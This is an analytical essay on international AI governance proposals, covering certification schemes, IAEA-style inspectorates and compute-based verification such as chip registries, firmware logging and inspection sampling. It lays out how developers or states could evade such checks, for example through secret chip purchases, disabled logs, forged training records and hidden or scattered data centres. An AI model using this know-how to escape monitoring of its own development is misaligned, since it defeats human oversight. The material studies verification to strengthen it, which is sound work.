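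The designs are better evidence of whether the earlier proposal influenced the later one, and they share little beyond the name. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's IAIO issues no certificates and has no trade penalty. Its most distinctive feature, a neutral host country, is missing from the 2023 version. Both designs allow a modest start without a treaty, but Trager and colleagues could have taken that idea from ICANN, the private non-profit that runs the internet's domain name system, which they cite.

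Both groups also drew on Snidal's work. Erdélyi and Goldsmith took their account of hard and soft law from it, Trager and colleagues cite a different article of his, on standard-setting bodies, and he co-wrote the July paper. This shared influence alone would produce some similarity between the groups' proposals.

### Objections and replies

International standards take a long time to write, and AI changes quickly. Ho and colleagues pointed out that last year's frontier model may be outdated and widely available this year. They suggested that a few frontier states handle urgent risks first and that the organisation work with quicker expert bodies. Trager and colleagues thought that a private or public-private agency might revise its standards faster than a UN one. But states may question the legitimacy of such an agency. Those that want more influence over ICANN, the private nonprofit that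 coordinates internet domain names, often criticise its lack of legitimate oversight, even though it does its job well.

Secrecy makes standards harder to keep up to date. Suppose a standard applies to every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and a company finds a way to get the same results with a tenth as much. Its next model could fall below the threshold and still be as capable as one far above it. The agency would need to know about the method to adjust the threshold, but the company would have strong reasons to hide it. Trager and colleagues replied that regulators could estimate efficiency from a model's training compute and test scores, without seeing the algorithm, and that a state could recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons. They conceded that governments would still withhold some information the agency needed.

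WTO rules could be another obstacle, because they limit discrimination between countries. Trager and colleagues argued that the rules let states restrict trade to protect safety, health and essential security, and thought the trade bans would probably pass the WTO's necessity test if they were effective. WTO law also favours restrictions that follow international standards, which the IAIO would supply.

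The argument is open to challenge. Whether WTO law covers AI at all is debatable, as the authors say. The exceptions usually apply to a finished product, while the IAIO ban depends on where a company trained a model, and the authors say only that the exceptions "can arguably" reach production methods. A challenger would probably start with the necessity test, which asks whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. An obvious candidate would be to admit products from a well-inspected firm in an uncertified country, which the proposal rules out by certifying only countries.

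Ho and colleagues worried about why states would join at all. They noted that many states outside the FATF adopt its standards because they see a benefit, and they suggested access to AI or computing power as further incentives. Trager and colleagues relied on access to markets, citing research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties tied to trade are more likely to achieve their aims. But this incentive only works once most of the large markets have joined, because until then an uncertified country can sell to the many customers elsewhere.

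The large powers also have less in common on AI, where they compete, than they did in the older cases. The nuclear-armed states all wanted to stop others from getting nuclear weapons, and they had similar interests in aviation, which made both the IAEA and ICAO easier to run. The proposed remedy is to reserve board seats for whichever states have the most advanced AI industries at the time, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That may bring in the leading states but reduce other states' trust in the agency.

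The paper doesn't fully answer whether national inspections can be trusted. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency's inspections to those of an elevator company. He said a sign saying that the owner of the house had inspected the elevator might not be as credible as one from the company. Trager and colleagues quote him to recommend the IAIO's monitoring service to smaller states, but the comparison applies with more force to the United States and China, which would inspect their own companies. Self-inspection makes the scheme acceptable to the leading states, but it also makes their certificates the hardest to trust. The IAIO could examine their regulators, and knowing where the world's AI chips are would help it judge them, but it would depend on information from the governments under review.

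Erdélyi and Goldsmith had already raised an objection that the later proposals should have addressed. Drawing on studies of how international rules take hold, they argued that when powerful states force rules on weaker ones, the changes stay symbolic and soon fail in practice. A country that passes an AI law only to keep exporting might well enforce it half-heartedly.

The records of the FATF and ICAO don't settle whether such an agency would work. By the FATF's own figures, the share of countries in line with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but better aircraft must account for much of that, and national regulators, airlines and airports affect safety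 more directly than ICAO does. Under the certification scheme, the IAIO would guard against half-hearted compliance by checking whether a regulator can enforce its rules as well as whether the rules exist. It would also offer training and experts, as ICAO did for Kyrgyzstan after an audit in 2016.

### After the summit

Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to agree on milestones, and they wanted the structure of the new regime to be ready within six months. Their precedent was ICAO's founding convention, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in late 1944. The Bletchley declaration set no timetable for an IAIO. States later created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue through the UN, but neither has the power to certify anyone.

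In 2023, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These controls work much like the IAIO's export ban, but they are based on strategic rivalry rather than certification, so a restricted country can't get chips by improving its AI regulation.

American opposition would be a serious obstacle. Washington would see an IAIO as more or less the centralised control that Kratsios rejected at the UN, even though it would leave inspection to national regulators. The proposal allows a smaller group of states to begin alone, but if the United States stayed uncertified, the import rule would require those states to shut out American AI products, which many of their companies depend on.

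## An inspecting agency modelled on the IAEA

Under the certification scheme of August 2023, each country's officials would inspect its own AI companies. Other authors wanted an agency with its own inspectors, modelled on the IAEA, whose safeguards combine declarations by states with measurements and visits. Maas and Villalobos found proposals of this type especially common. The idea became famous in 2023, but several designs already existed, and some of them answered questions that the 2023 calls for an agency left open.

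### The designs before 2023

Grant Wilson proposed an Emerging Technologies Treaty in 2013 after reviewing existing treaties on dangerous research and finding them too weak. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no body to check whether members comply, and talks on an inspection system stalled after the Bush administration walked out in 2001. Wilson wanted one treaty for nanotechnology, bioengineering and AI, with roughly the same rules everywhere, because a project banned in one country could otherwise move to another. He cited Richard Seed, an American physicist who threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States outlawed it.

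Wilson suggested modelling the treaty's body of experts on the US Environmental Protection Agency. The experts could require permits, write laboratory safety rules or ban a technology outright. If the experts found reasonable grounds for concern, the technology's developers would have to rebut the finding before continuing. Even if nobody could estimate a risk, the experts could order inexpensive precautions against the worst case. For AI, Wilson gave the example of requiring an approved failsafe in any superintelligent system that controlled weapons. Member states could overrule the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote. Writers at IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, considered the UN Environment Programme as a host for such work but thought a new body might be better, since AI seemed to fall outside the programme's mandate.

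Five years later, *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018), published in a journal of the UN's telecommunications agency, considered a race between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. It proposed a global watchdog to track AGI programmes, with the legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful ones, and a joint UN project to build AGI for everyone. Alexey Turchin and his co-authors were more explicit about what it would take to stop a programme in another country. Their UN-backed control agency would be "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI" (quoted in Maas and Villalobos).

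Reinmar Nindler's proposal followed the IAEA most closely. He gave his enforcement agency the mission "to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of artificial intelligence to peace, health and prosperity", which is the wording of the IAEA's statute with AI in place of atomic energy. The agency would draft safety protocols under a treaty on safe AI research. In extreme cases, the UN Security Council could back the agency with force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council order sanctions or military action.

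The United States and China are permanent members of the Council, and each can veto any such resolution. Nindler's ultimate sanction could therefore be used against a small state with a rogue laboratory, but not against the two countries that lead in AI, where a dangerous system is most likely to appear.

Simon Chesterman's proposal was narrower and more detailed. His International Artificial Intelligence Agency would centre on a red line against turning AI into a weapon. Narrowly, this meant autonomous weapons that kill without meaningful human control. More broadly, it covered any system that posed a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable. The agency would write safety standards, collect and share information about dangerous systems, and warn governments early of an emergency. It would also develop the forensic skill to trace a "rogue" AI to whoever was responsible for it. Chesterman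 wanted to copy the IAEA's structure, in which a Board of Governors oversees operations and the full membership meets only once a year.

Chesterman's broad red line is hard to apply because he gave inspectors no measurable sign that a system is about to become uncontrollable. Wilson's "reasonable grounds for concern" has the same weakness. Both tests depend on a panel's judgment, which a government could easily dispute.

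### What the callers of 2023 asked for

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed the agency in one paragraph of an OpenAI post in May 2023. It would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, the computing power used to train a model. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed them. Companies might begin by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. The three wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to national governments. Developers below the threshold would need no licence or audit. They also suggested an agreement, perhaps backed by the agency, to limit the annual growth of frontier AI capabilities.

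The three did not say who would govern the agency or what would happen to a country that refused an inspection. Their position at OpenAI also gave readers a reason for suspicion. Howard, writing about central control over frontier AI in general, argued that it would favour the companies already in the lead and anyone willing to steal their models. An agency with a threshold would burden OpenAI before a start-up, which weakens this objection a little, but it would also make it harder for the start-up to catch up.

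Guterres's support in June brought the idea into the UN. The Elders called on states to ask the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, through the General Assembly, to draft a treaty for an International AI Safety Agency. Their models were the IAEA and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They wanted the agency to keep AI within safety protocols and international law, including human rights treaties. They also wanted an institution like the IAEA to share AI's benefits with poorer countries. This remit is much wider than the one in the OpenAI post.

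The campaign group PauseAI used the same name for a body with a more specific power. Developers would need the agency's approval to deploy AI systems or to start new training runs above a certain size. A later version of the plan, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares with others, also covered models that developers expected to be more capable than GPT-4. PauseAI admitted that this would be hard to predict or enforce. Oliver Guest, building on an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky, called for an agency that would verify compliance with training standards through on-site inspections and mechanisms built into the chips.

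| Design | What the agency would act on | Its strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Any emerging technology with reasonable grounds for concern | A ban in every member state |
| Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy | AGI programmes | Halting unlawful ones |
| Nindler | AI research and development | Force, if the Security Council agrees |
| Chesterman | Autonomous weapons; uncontrollable systems | Graduated enforcement |
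| OpenAI | Efforts above a capability or compute threshold | Limits on deployment |
| The Elders | Powerful AI in general | Left to those who draft the treaty |
| Guest | Training, under shared standards | Inspections and checks built into chips |
| PauseAI | Large training runs and deployments | Refusal of approval |

The newer proposals are better at specifying when an inspection should happen. A compute threshold is a number that two hostile governments can both check, unlike a real risk of uncontainability. The older proposals are better on what happens afterwards, such as who can overrule the experts and who steps in when a state defies them. Gutierrez's proposal did include a way to handle disputes. Its technical bodies could issue a "red notice" about a dangerous system, named after Interpol's alerts, and both the developer and member states could contest the notice before an arbitration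 board. Few of the better-known calls had anything comparable.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, complained in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the calls of mid-2023 had no substantive proposal behind them. He also wrote that an IAEA for AI was "originally proposed" at that time. His list of nineteen earlier discussions omits both Nindler and Chesterman, although it includes the review by Maas and Villalobos, which describes them. If a specialist could overlook the older designs in 2024, it is plausible that company executives and retired presidents hadn't read them in 2023.

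Belfield gave his proposed agency nearly the same mission as Nindler's, but he quoted the IAEA statute just before stating that mission, so the common source fully explains the similarity.

### How the IAEA got its powers

The IAEA was much weaker when it opened than the agency all these authors had in mind. President Eisenhower proposed it to the UN in 1953. Eighty-one states approved its statute in October 1956, and it began the following July, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore. It adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. Belfield notes that the early rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

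The IAEA's power to inspect in most of the world came from a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union expected many more countries to build nuclear weapons and tacitly cooperated to prevent it. Negotiations on the treaty began in earnest in Geneva in 1965, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. The treaty also provided for peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

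Safeguards under the NPT still had a serious gap. Inspectors checked the material a state had declared, and in 1991 they learned that Iraq had built a hidden nuclear programme alongside its declared one. The IAEA responded by making more use of its existing legal authority. Its members also negotiated the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary addition to a state's safeguards agreement that strengthened the agency's ability to verify compliance. Mayhew (2023), of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, found that most changes to safeguards had come in reaction to outside events, though the agency's staff and members sometimes acted earlier, as when the secretariat tightened the standard text of a protocol that excused countries with little nuclear material from most checks.

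Sepasspour and Law both drew attention to these delays when people began to invoke the IAEA. Maas and Villalobos, who cite them, added that such a slow build-up might not suit advanced AI. An AI agency founded in 2023 that kept to the IAEA's timetable would get its equivalent of the NPT in 2034 and of the Additional Protocol in 2063. Altman and his colleagues thought it conceivable that AI would outperform experts in most fields by 2033, ten years after their post.

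Others drew more hopeful conclusions from the same history. One argument from RSIS was that AI regulators could learn from the IAEA's record and need not take decades. Belfield saw the IAEA's slow growth as a point in favour of the model, since it began with narrow rules and now has 178 member states and carries out intrusive inspections. But he also expected that by 2030 companies could train models with 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, and he allowed years or even decades for building the institutions. Those two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the first phases provide most of the needed oversight.

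The pattern of reacting to failures may be a bigger problem than the slow pace. States could recover from the shock of Iraq's programme because inspectors found it before Iraq had a bomb. People who want an agency for existential risk can't assume that a failure would leave a chance to learn from it.

### Whether the comparison holds

According to CIRSD, an international relations think tank, AI experts and executives generally supported the comparison in the summer of 2023, while nuclear specialists generally opposed it. Some of the specialists' objections are much stronger than others.

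Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda opposed what they saw as a wish to ban dangerous AI wholesale, writing that regulating AI indiscriminately would be "akin to regulating the concept of nuclear fission itself". Hardly any of the proposals would have done this. The OpenAI leaders exempted everything below their threshold, PauseAI exempted small training runs, and Chesterman's proposal covered only weapons and uncontrollable systems. The objection applies more to Turchin's quasi-world government, but nobody was campaigning for that in 2023.

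Ian Stewart objected that inspectors can't safeguard AI systems the way they safeguard nuclear material. Uranium has a weight and a location, so an inspector can check the amount in a store against the records and notice if some is missing. But a trained model is a file, and a thief can copy it without anything going missing. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) likewise argued that the technologies are too different for the nuclear model to work well.

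Belfield replied that this is true of the finished model but not of how companies make it. Training a frontier model takes expensive chips, large buildings and a great deal of electricity. He estimated that a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He compared a training run to uranium enrichment, a stage of production that outsiders can monitor.

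The reply gives inspectors something to look for, and would help them catch a company that started an unannounced training run in a known data centre. It doesn't help them once a model exists and somebody has copied it. Belfield also conceded that his plan would make much less sense if scaling stopped bringing worthwhile gains, or if better algorithms or training across many sites removed the need for huge data centres.

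It would also be hard to judge what inspectors find. An IAEA inspector knows how much enriched uranium makes a bomb, but no comparable figure exists for a dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues report that the British AI safety institute has said its tests can't yet certify a system as safe. An agency could establish that a company had broken a rule about compute or reporting well before it could establish that a model was dangerous. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec examines each of the IAEA's methods to see which ones AI inspectors might use.

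### Advisory missions instead of inspections

Stewart thought the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service was a better model than its safeguards. The service sends experts to countries that are developing nuclear programmes, where they act as an independent third party and assess whether the country's regulation is ready.

One advantage of such a mission for AI is that governments invite it, so nobody has to negotiate a right to enter. Because it examines regulators and security, its members don't need an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. It could also address theft, which ordinary safeguards handle badly. Nuclear missions look at how a country protects its material against thieves and saboteurs, and AI missions could look at how companies protect their models. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers. When Belfield wrote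 in 2024, no company had reached the third, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees.

But the missions would do little about deliberate cheating, since a government with a secret project wouldn't invite the experts to see it. Stewart's proposal is better seen as help for willing countries than as a replacement for inspectors, and in practice it resembles the certification scheme's audits of national regulators. Unlike the other designs, it could start soon, without a treaty.

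### The problem of agreement

Bill Drexel and Michael Depp argued that even if inspections worked technically, states would find such close oversight too difficult to negotiate. This has held up best of all the objections. McNamara pointed out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that analogies between AI and nuclear arms control became popular again just as several arms control treaties were collapsing.

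Defenders can cite the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreement despite their hostility. But by 1968 both already had large arsenals, and they were mostly agreeing on limits for other countries, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the leaders in AI. Belfield thought there was "a remarkable degree of agreement" among the main states that frontier AI could threaten national security, and he expected tests of new models to provide the missing evidence of how serious the threat was. But agreement that a technology is dangerous can also lead a government to try to get it first.

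Signing a treaty does not settle what happens after a violation. The IAEA's inspectors report violations, and enforcement then passes to the UN. The critic Watson said that the IAEA model had already failed. Belfield answered that most assessments credit the agency with building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. Those achievements are real, but none of them is enforcement, so Watson and Belfield were partly talking about different things.

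Some of the dangers would come from governments themselves. Wasil's *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), published in *Lawfare*, gives the example of a state that tells an advanced AI system to develop new biological weapons. If that state or one of its allies has a veto in the Security Council, the inspectors' report may lead to no action. AMC Insights (2026), an Uppsala University publication, describes the same weakness in challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects another of cheating. States have tended not to demand them when a great power backs the suspect. AMC Insights proposes that unusual patterns in the use of computing power trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. A powerful state could still refuse to admit the inspectors.

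### Designs and calls since 2023

The Millennium Project (2024), a futures research network, asked experts about a UN agency that would certify how each country licenses non-military AGI, perhaps with the WTO, the UN's telecommunications agency and the UN Development Programme handling parts of the work. The agency would belong to the UN system, as the IAEA does, but use the method of the certification scheme. Belfield described the difference between certification and the IAEA model as one of degree, since certifiers check a jurisdiction while an agency like the IAEA also checks individual firms and data centres.

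His own plan puts inspectors last, after four phases that build up to them:

1. National safety institutes test the next generation of frontier models.
2. The institutes set up shared systems for data and agree on how to test.
3. Governments use the AI summits to turn this into common standards, such as how secure a developer must be at each level of risk.
4. Monitors compare what companies publish with what they promised, and try out remote checks on computing use.
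5. Auditors visit the largest data centres.

Belfield proposed a separate agreement, his counterpart to the NPT, that would let only countries complying with the agency's standards import the most advanced chips. He said the IAEA gets much of its strength from the treaty behind it. Aviation and shipping regulators have no equivalent treaty, and neither did the agency proposed in the OpenAI post.

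Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty without a central inspectorate. It would set a compute threshold, require audits of models, security and company governance above it, and let an international network of safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. National bodies already exist in many countries, so this arrangement could start faster than a new central agency. The power to pause would be hard to use, because a national institute that ordered its own country's leading company to stop would need its government's support when the government had the most to lose by giving it.

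Judit Bayer regarded the comparison with the IAEA as only partly valid, because AI development is decentralised and moves fast. Her *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* sets out a form of control that needs no inspectors. Customers reach many of the most powerful models through an API, a connection to a model that runs on the company's own computers. Bayer's organisation, which the European Union would launch, would license these connections and remove violators from a public register. States, companies, researchers and civil society would share control of the organisation, and a rapid-response unit could meet within hours. The scheme would catch a company that openly sold a dangerous service but, as Bayer acknowledges, would miss a laboratory that used its model in private. Such private use worried the people who first called for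 an IAEA for AI.

Governments have proposed much less than outside groups. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed in early 2025 came from researchers, think tanks and campaigners. The closest to an official proposal that Belfield mentions came from France, where a national commission recommended a World AI Organization to define binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations for the 2025 summit in France, wanted to launch the organization at the summit.

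On 23 September 2026, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, briefed the Security Council on AI, the Associated Press reported. Nindler wanted the Council, where the United States has a veto, to back his agency.

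## Checking compliance through computing power

Shavit pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that training a model to design medicines and training one to break into computers use the same hardware and differ only in their code and data, so an inspector in a data centre can't tell from the chips which is happening. Any body that enforces limits on AI therefore needs a method of verification, a way for the parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. Most of the people who called for an inspectorate in 2023 didn't offer one.

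### What earlier writers had to offer

Arms control specialists knew well that software leaves few traces, since a government can hide a program or swap it for a harmless version before inspectors visit. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nothing comparable to a nuclear inspector's measurements can yet detect a harmful AI system before it does harm.

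But training a large model leaves a trace in the chips it needs. In a 2020 discussion of whether to centralise AI governance, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp remarked in passing that an international body could govern large-scale compute. They didn't settle how such a body would know what anyone was computing.

Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors gave the question more attention in a 2020 report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They focused more on companies' promises than on treaties. A company might claim that it had protected its users' data or tested a system for bias, and outsiders had no way to tell whether this was true. The report recommended outside audits, rewards for people who found flaws, and audit trails that record how a company built a system. It also called for secure AI chips and asked at least one laboratory to measure the compute behind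 a single project in great detail so that others could learn from the attempt.

These measures would help an honest company prove its honesty, but they wouldn't do much against a state that kept false records. Still, the report had two elements of the later scheme, a record of training and a count of compute. Shavit cites Brundage's earlier report on malicious uses of AI but not this one. But he thanks Brundage for comments, along with Shahar Avin and Jade Leung, who also co-authored the 2020 report, so the missing citation probably doesn't mean he was unaware of it.

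### Shavit's scheme, step by step

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, published his scheme in March 2023, the same month as the pause letter. He assumed that a developer would break a rule if it could still look compliant, and that it might have help from a government's hackers. The rules could limit total compute, the content of the training data, or a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities.

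1. **Register the chips.** Governments count AI chips as they leave the factory and keep a directory of who owns each one. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023, so the count is feasible.
2. **Log the training.** At random moments, the chip's built-in software, its firmware, copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. This part consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The chip then stores a hash of the copy, a short code that reveals nothing about the weights but would change if they did.
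3. **Keep a record.** The developer saves a transcript of the run, with its data, its settings and several intermediate versions of the model. It gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript.
4. **Inspect a sample.** Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They confirm the serial number, look for tampering and read the logged hashes. Developers who don't want foreigners in their data centres can send the chips to a neutral site.
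5. **Match the log to the record.** The developer loads the transcript into a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. These computers repeat selected stretches of the training and check that they lead to the logged weights. Other programs then check whether the run followed the rules, and the inspectors see the result without seeing the data.

A developer could try to cheat by buying chips secretly, disabling the logs or inventing a false record. The directory guards against secret purchases, physical inspection against disabled logs, and the repeated training against false records. If the developer refuses to take part in any one step, the inspectors can treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

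Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. For a training run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect that year reduces to:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Here p is the desired probability of catching the run, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating log. Suppose a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, and secretly trains a model the size of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. If the run is spread over a year, it needs only about 82 of the chips. Each chip logs its memory every ten days on average, so it has a 95 per cent chance of doing so in a given month. That makes q about 0.0008, so inspectors must examine roughly 3,000 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching the company. For a run fifty times larger, they need to examine only 60.

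Shavit also estimated that a worldwide system would need 232 inspectors to catch any run of about 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of compute) among ten million chips, assuming that each inspector could check a thousand chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips, according to an Epoch AI count cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). On Shavit's other assumptions, this would double the staff to about 460, which is still affordable. Raising the compute threshold tenfold would cut the number of inspectors to a tenth.

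### The steps that needed new technology

Registering chips required the least invention, because few companies make them and governments already traced chips to enforce export controls. But hundreds of thousands had already been sold. Many of these lacked the security features the scheme needed, and governments might never locate some of the chips.

Logging posed a more difficult problem because laboratories also use AI chips for other heavy computing, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to distinguish this work from training. Until somebody found one, governments would have to exempt some chips. Inspectors could then verify only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the developer let them monitor, a much weaker assurance than a treaty needs.

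Matching the log to the record was the hardest step. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing power as the run itself, and small hardware errors make even an honest repetition drift from the original. Shavit started from Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method for model owners to show that they did the training. Other researchers had already found ways to fool it. His version had to be stricter, because a cheating developer knows the true record and might spend more on a forgery than on the training. He left a secure method to future work.

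One partial solution was to make developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know what the chips will log. But in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts, much of the data doesn't exist until training has begun. This limitation matters more than it did in 2023 because reinforcement learning has since become a large part of how companies build frontier models.

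The two sides also needed computers they both trusted, which Shavit expected to be difficult to maintain. He described his paper as a design with a list of open problems and accepted that the guarantees would be weaker if some of those problems had no solution.

### Baker's lessons from nuclear treaties

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) asked whether states would tolerate such checks. He reviewed three groups of treaties: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, American agreements with Moscow to limit arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system that states had used widely had no known major failure. He concluded that, with preparation, the problems of checking AI treaties would be no worse than ones that states had already managed. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's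 policy team.

Baker expected the first complaint about chip inspections to concern secrecy. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their missile bases. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Baker thought chip inspections could be equally discreet if someone first developed methods to protect the developer's data.

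The comparison with warhead inspections makes AI inspections look a little easier than they would be. A foreign inspector who glimpses a warhead still can't build one, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Companies would therefore want stronger protection than the soft covers used to hide warheads from inspectors.

Baker estimated that nuclear inspections cause lost power production worth about 0.002 per cent of the world economy. For AI chips he estimated 0.006 per cent, assuming that each examination put a hundred chips out of use for a day. He called these figures extremely rough. They also exclude the cost of building the logging into chips and running it, which he hoped research and narrow rules could keep down. Shavit thought developers would accept an extra 1 per cent on their training costs much more easily than 20 per cent.

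Baker drew his advice on lead time from the slow growth of nuclear inspection. Early negotiators would have found today's unannounced inspections unacceptable, and changes that the IAEA's members could adopt by majority vote came years sooner than those that each country's legislature had to ratify. He therefore recommended an early, incomplete system for AI with flexible legal powers, so that governments could close the gaps quickly once they wanted to.

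His history also shows that an incomplete system can miss a secret programme. Iraq could hide one partly because the negotiators of the standard safeguards agreement seem to have assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and report them. Even under the stronger rules that followed, establishing that a country is hiding nothing takes a long time, while a secret AI project could finish training in a few months. In 2021 the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the strictest agreements had undeclared activity.

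### Which designs of 2023 used this work

Lewis Ho and colleagues cited Shavit in their July paper on international institutions. Brundage, Yoshua Bengio, Allan Dafoe and Gillian Hadfield helped write both that paper and the 2020 report. Andrea Miotti and his co-authors cited both Shavit and Baker in their plan for MAGIC, the single international AI facility, which would depend on knowing that nobody was training a rival model elsewhere.

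Other proposals took verification for granted. The OpenAI leaders wrote that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way", but did not explain how trackers would distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one. PauseAI's system of approvals only works if the agency can find the training runs that nobody submits. Oliver Guest's plan was more specific, and its checks built into chips made it closer to Shavit's.

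*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) groups the plan by Ho and colleagues with later ones, including Haydn Belfield's, and finds that they all depend on techniques that "do not yet exist at governance grade". These include secure compute meters on chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, both of which Shavit's plan already required in 2023.

### The research since 2023

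By 2026 verification had become a small research field. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists three major works on the field's open problems. Baker led one, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart wrote another, and Ben Harack, who had worked on the 2023 certification scheme, led the third.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared these three with five other proposals. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, six use satellites, and four use some cryptographic proof of training. The newer schemes rely less than Shavit's on any single mechanism. They add tamper-proof cameras and measure power and network traffic outside the chip, so a flaw in the firmware wouldn't make the whole system fail. As a last resort, an operator could cut the power to the building, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable. Their analysis leaves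 out law, commerce and sovereignty, where a forced shutdown would meet the most resistance.

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that avoids the problem of old chips. It sits on the wires between a data centre and the outside world, removes places in the traffic where someone could hide a message, and hashes what remains. An auditor can later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data, which a separate secure facility checks. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random picks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing the misreporting. The operator can also watch everything the device sends to the auditor, so neither side has to trust the other's processors.

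They expect a small team of engineers to be able to build a demonstration version in a few months. The device still needs guards to ensure that no other connection exists. It doesn't reveal whether a declared task is allowed, and it can't find undeclared data centres.

### Cheaper and more scattered computing

Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden data centres to be the first part of compliance checking to fail. As training methods improve, developers need fewer chips for the same capability, and a smaller site is harder to tell from an ordinary building. Satellites reliably spot facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. By Shavit's figures, a run of about 10^26 FLOP needs roughly 4,000 H100s for a year if every chip works at full speed. A government willing to wait a year could therefore hide a run well above the 10^25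 FLOP he uses as an example in a building that satellites might miss.

Public records help only partly. Epoch AI had located the sites of 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owning company. It looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could presumably do better, but the gaps leave room for a secret stockpile. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began. Until tracking starts, the number of unregistered chips will keep growing, which is a strong reason to follow Baker's advice and start early.

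Developers can also spread training over many places. Shavit's scheme would still cover a run split between data centres with registered chips, because each chip would keep its logs. Consumer graphics cards are harder to deal with because the scheme deliberately leaves personal computers alone. In 2023 these cards exchanged data at 64 gigabytes a second, against 900 for an H100, so training on them was possible but slow and expensive. If that disadvantage shrinks, he suggested, governments could watch for data centres instead, or regulate the fast switches that connect many chips.

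A limit on training compute doesn't cover compute used after training, and companies now get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question. Shavit noted that a chip running a model also holds its weights, so inspectors could match them to a declared training run, but they couldn't do this with a stolen copy on somebody's own computer. A device like the one Cankaya and colleagues designed would cover the use of models in declared data centres, since customers' requests and the answers pass through the same wires.

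If better methods keep reducing the need for compute, governments might have to restrict the research that produces those methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how they could check compliance with such restrictions, but leaves open which research an agreement should ban. Researchers still need compute to test ideas, and few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could monitor both the compute and the people. Automated research would make monitoring the people much less useful.

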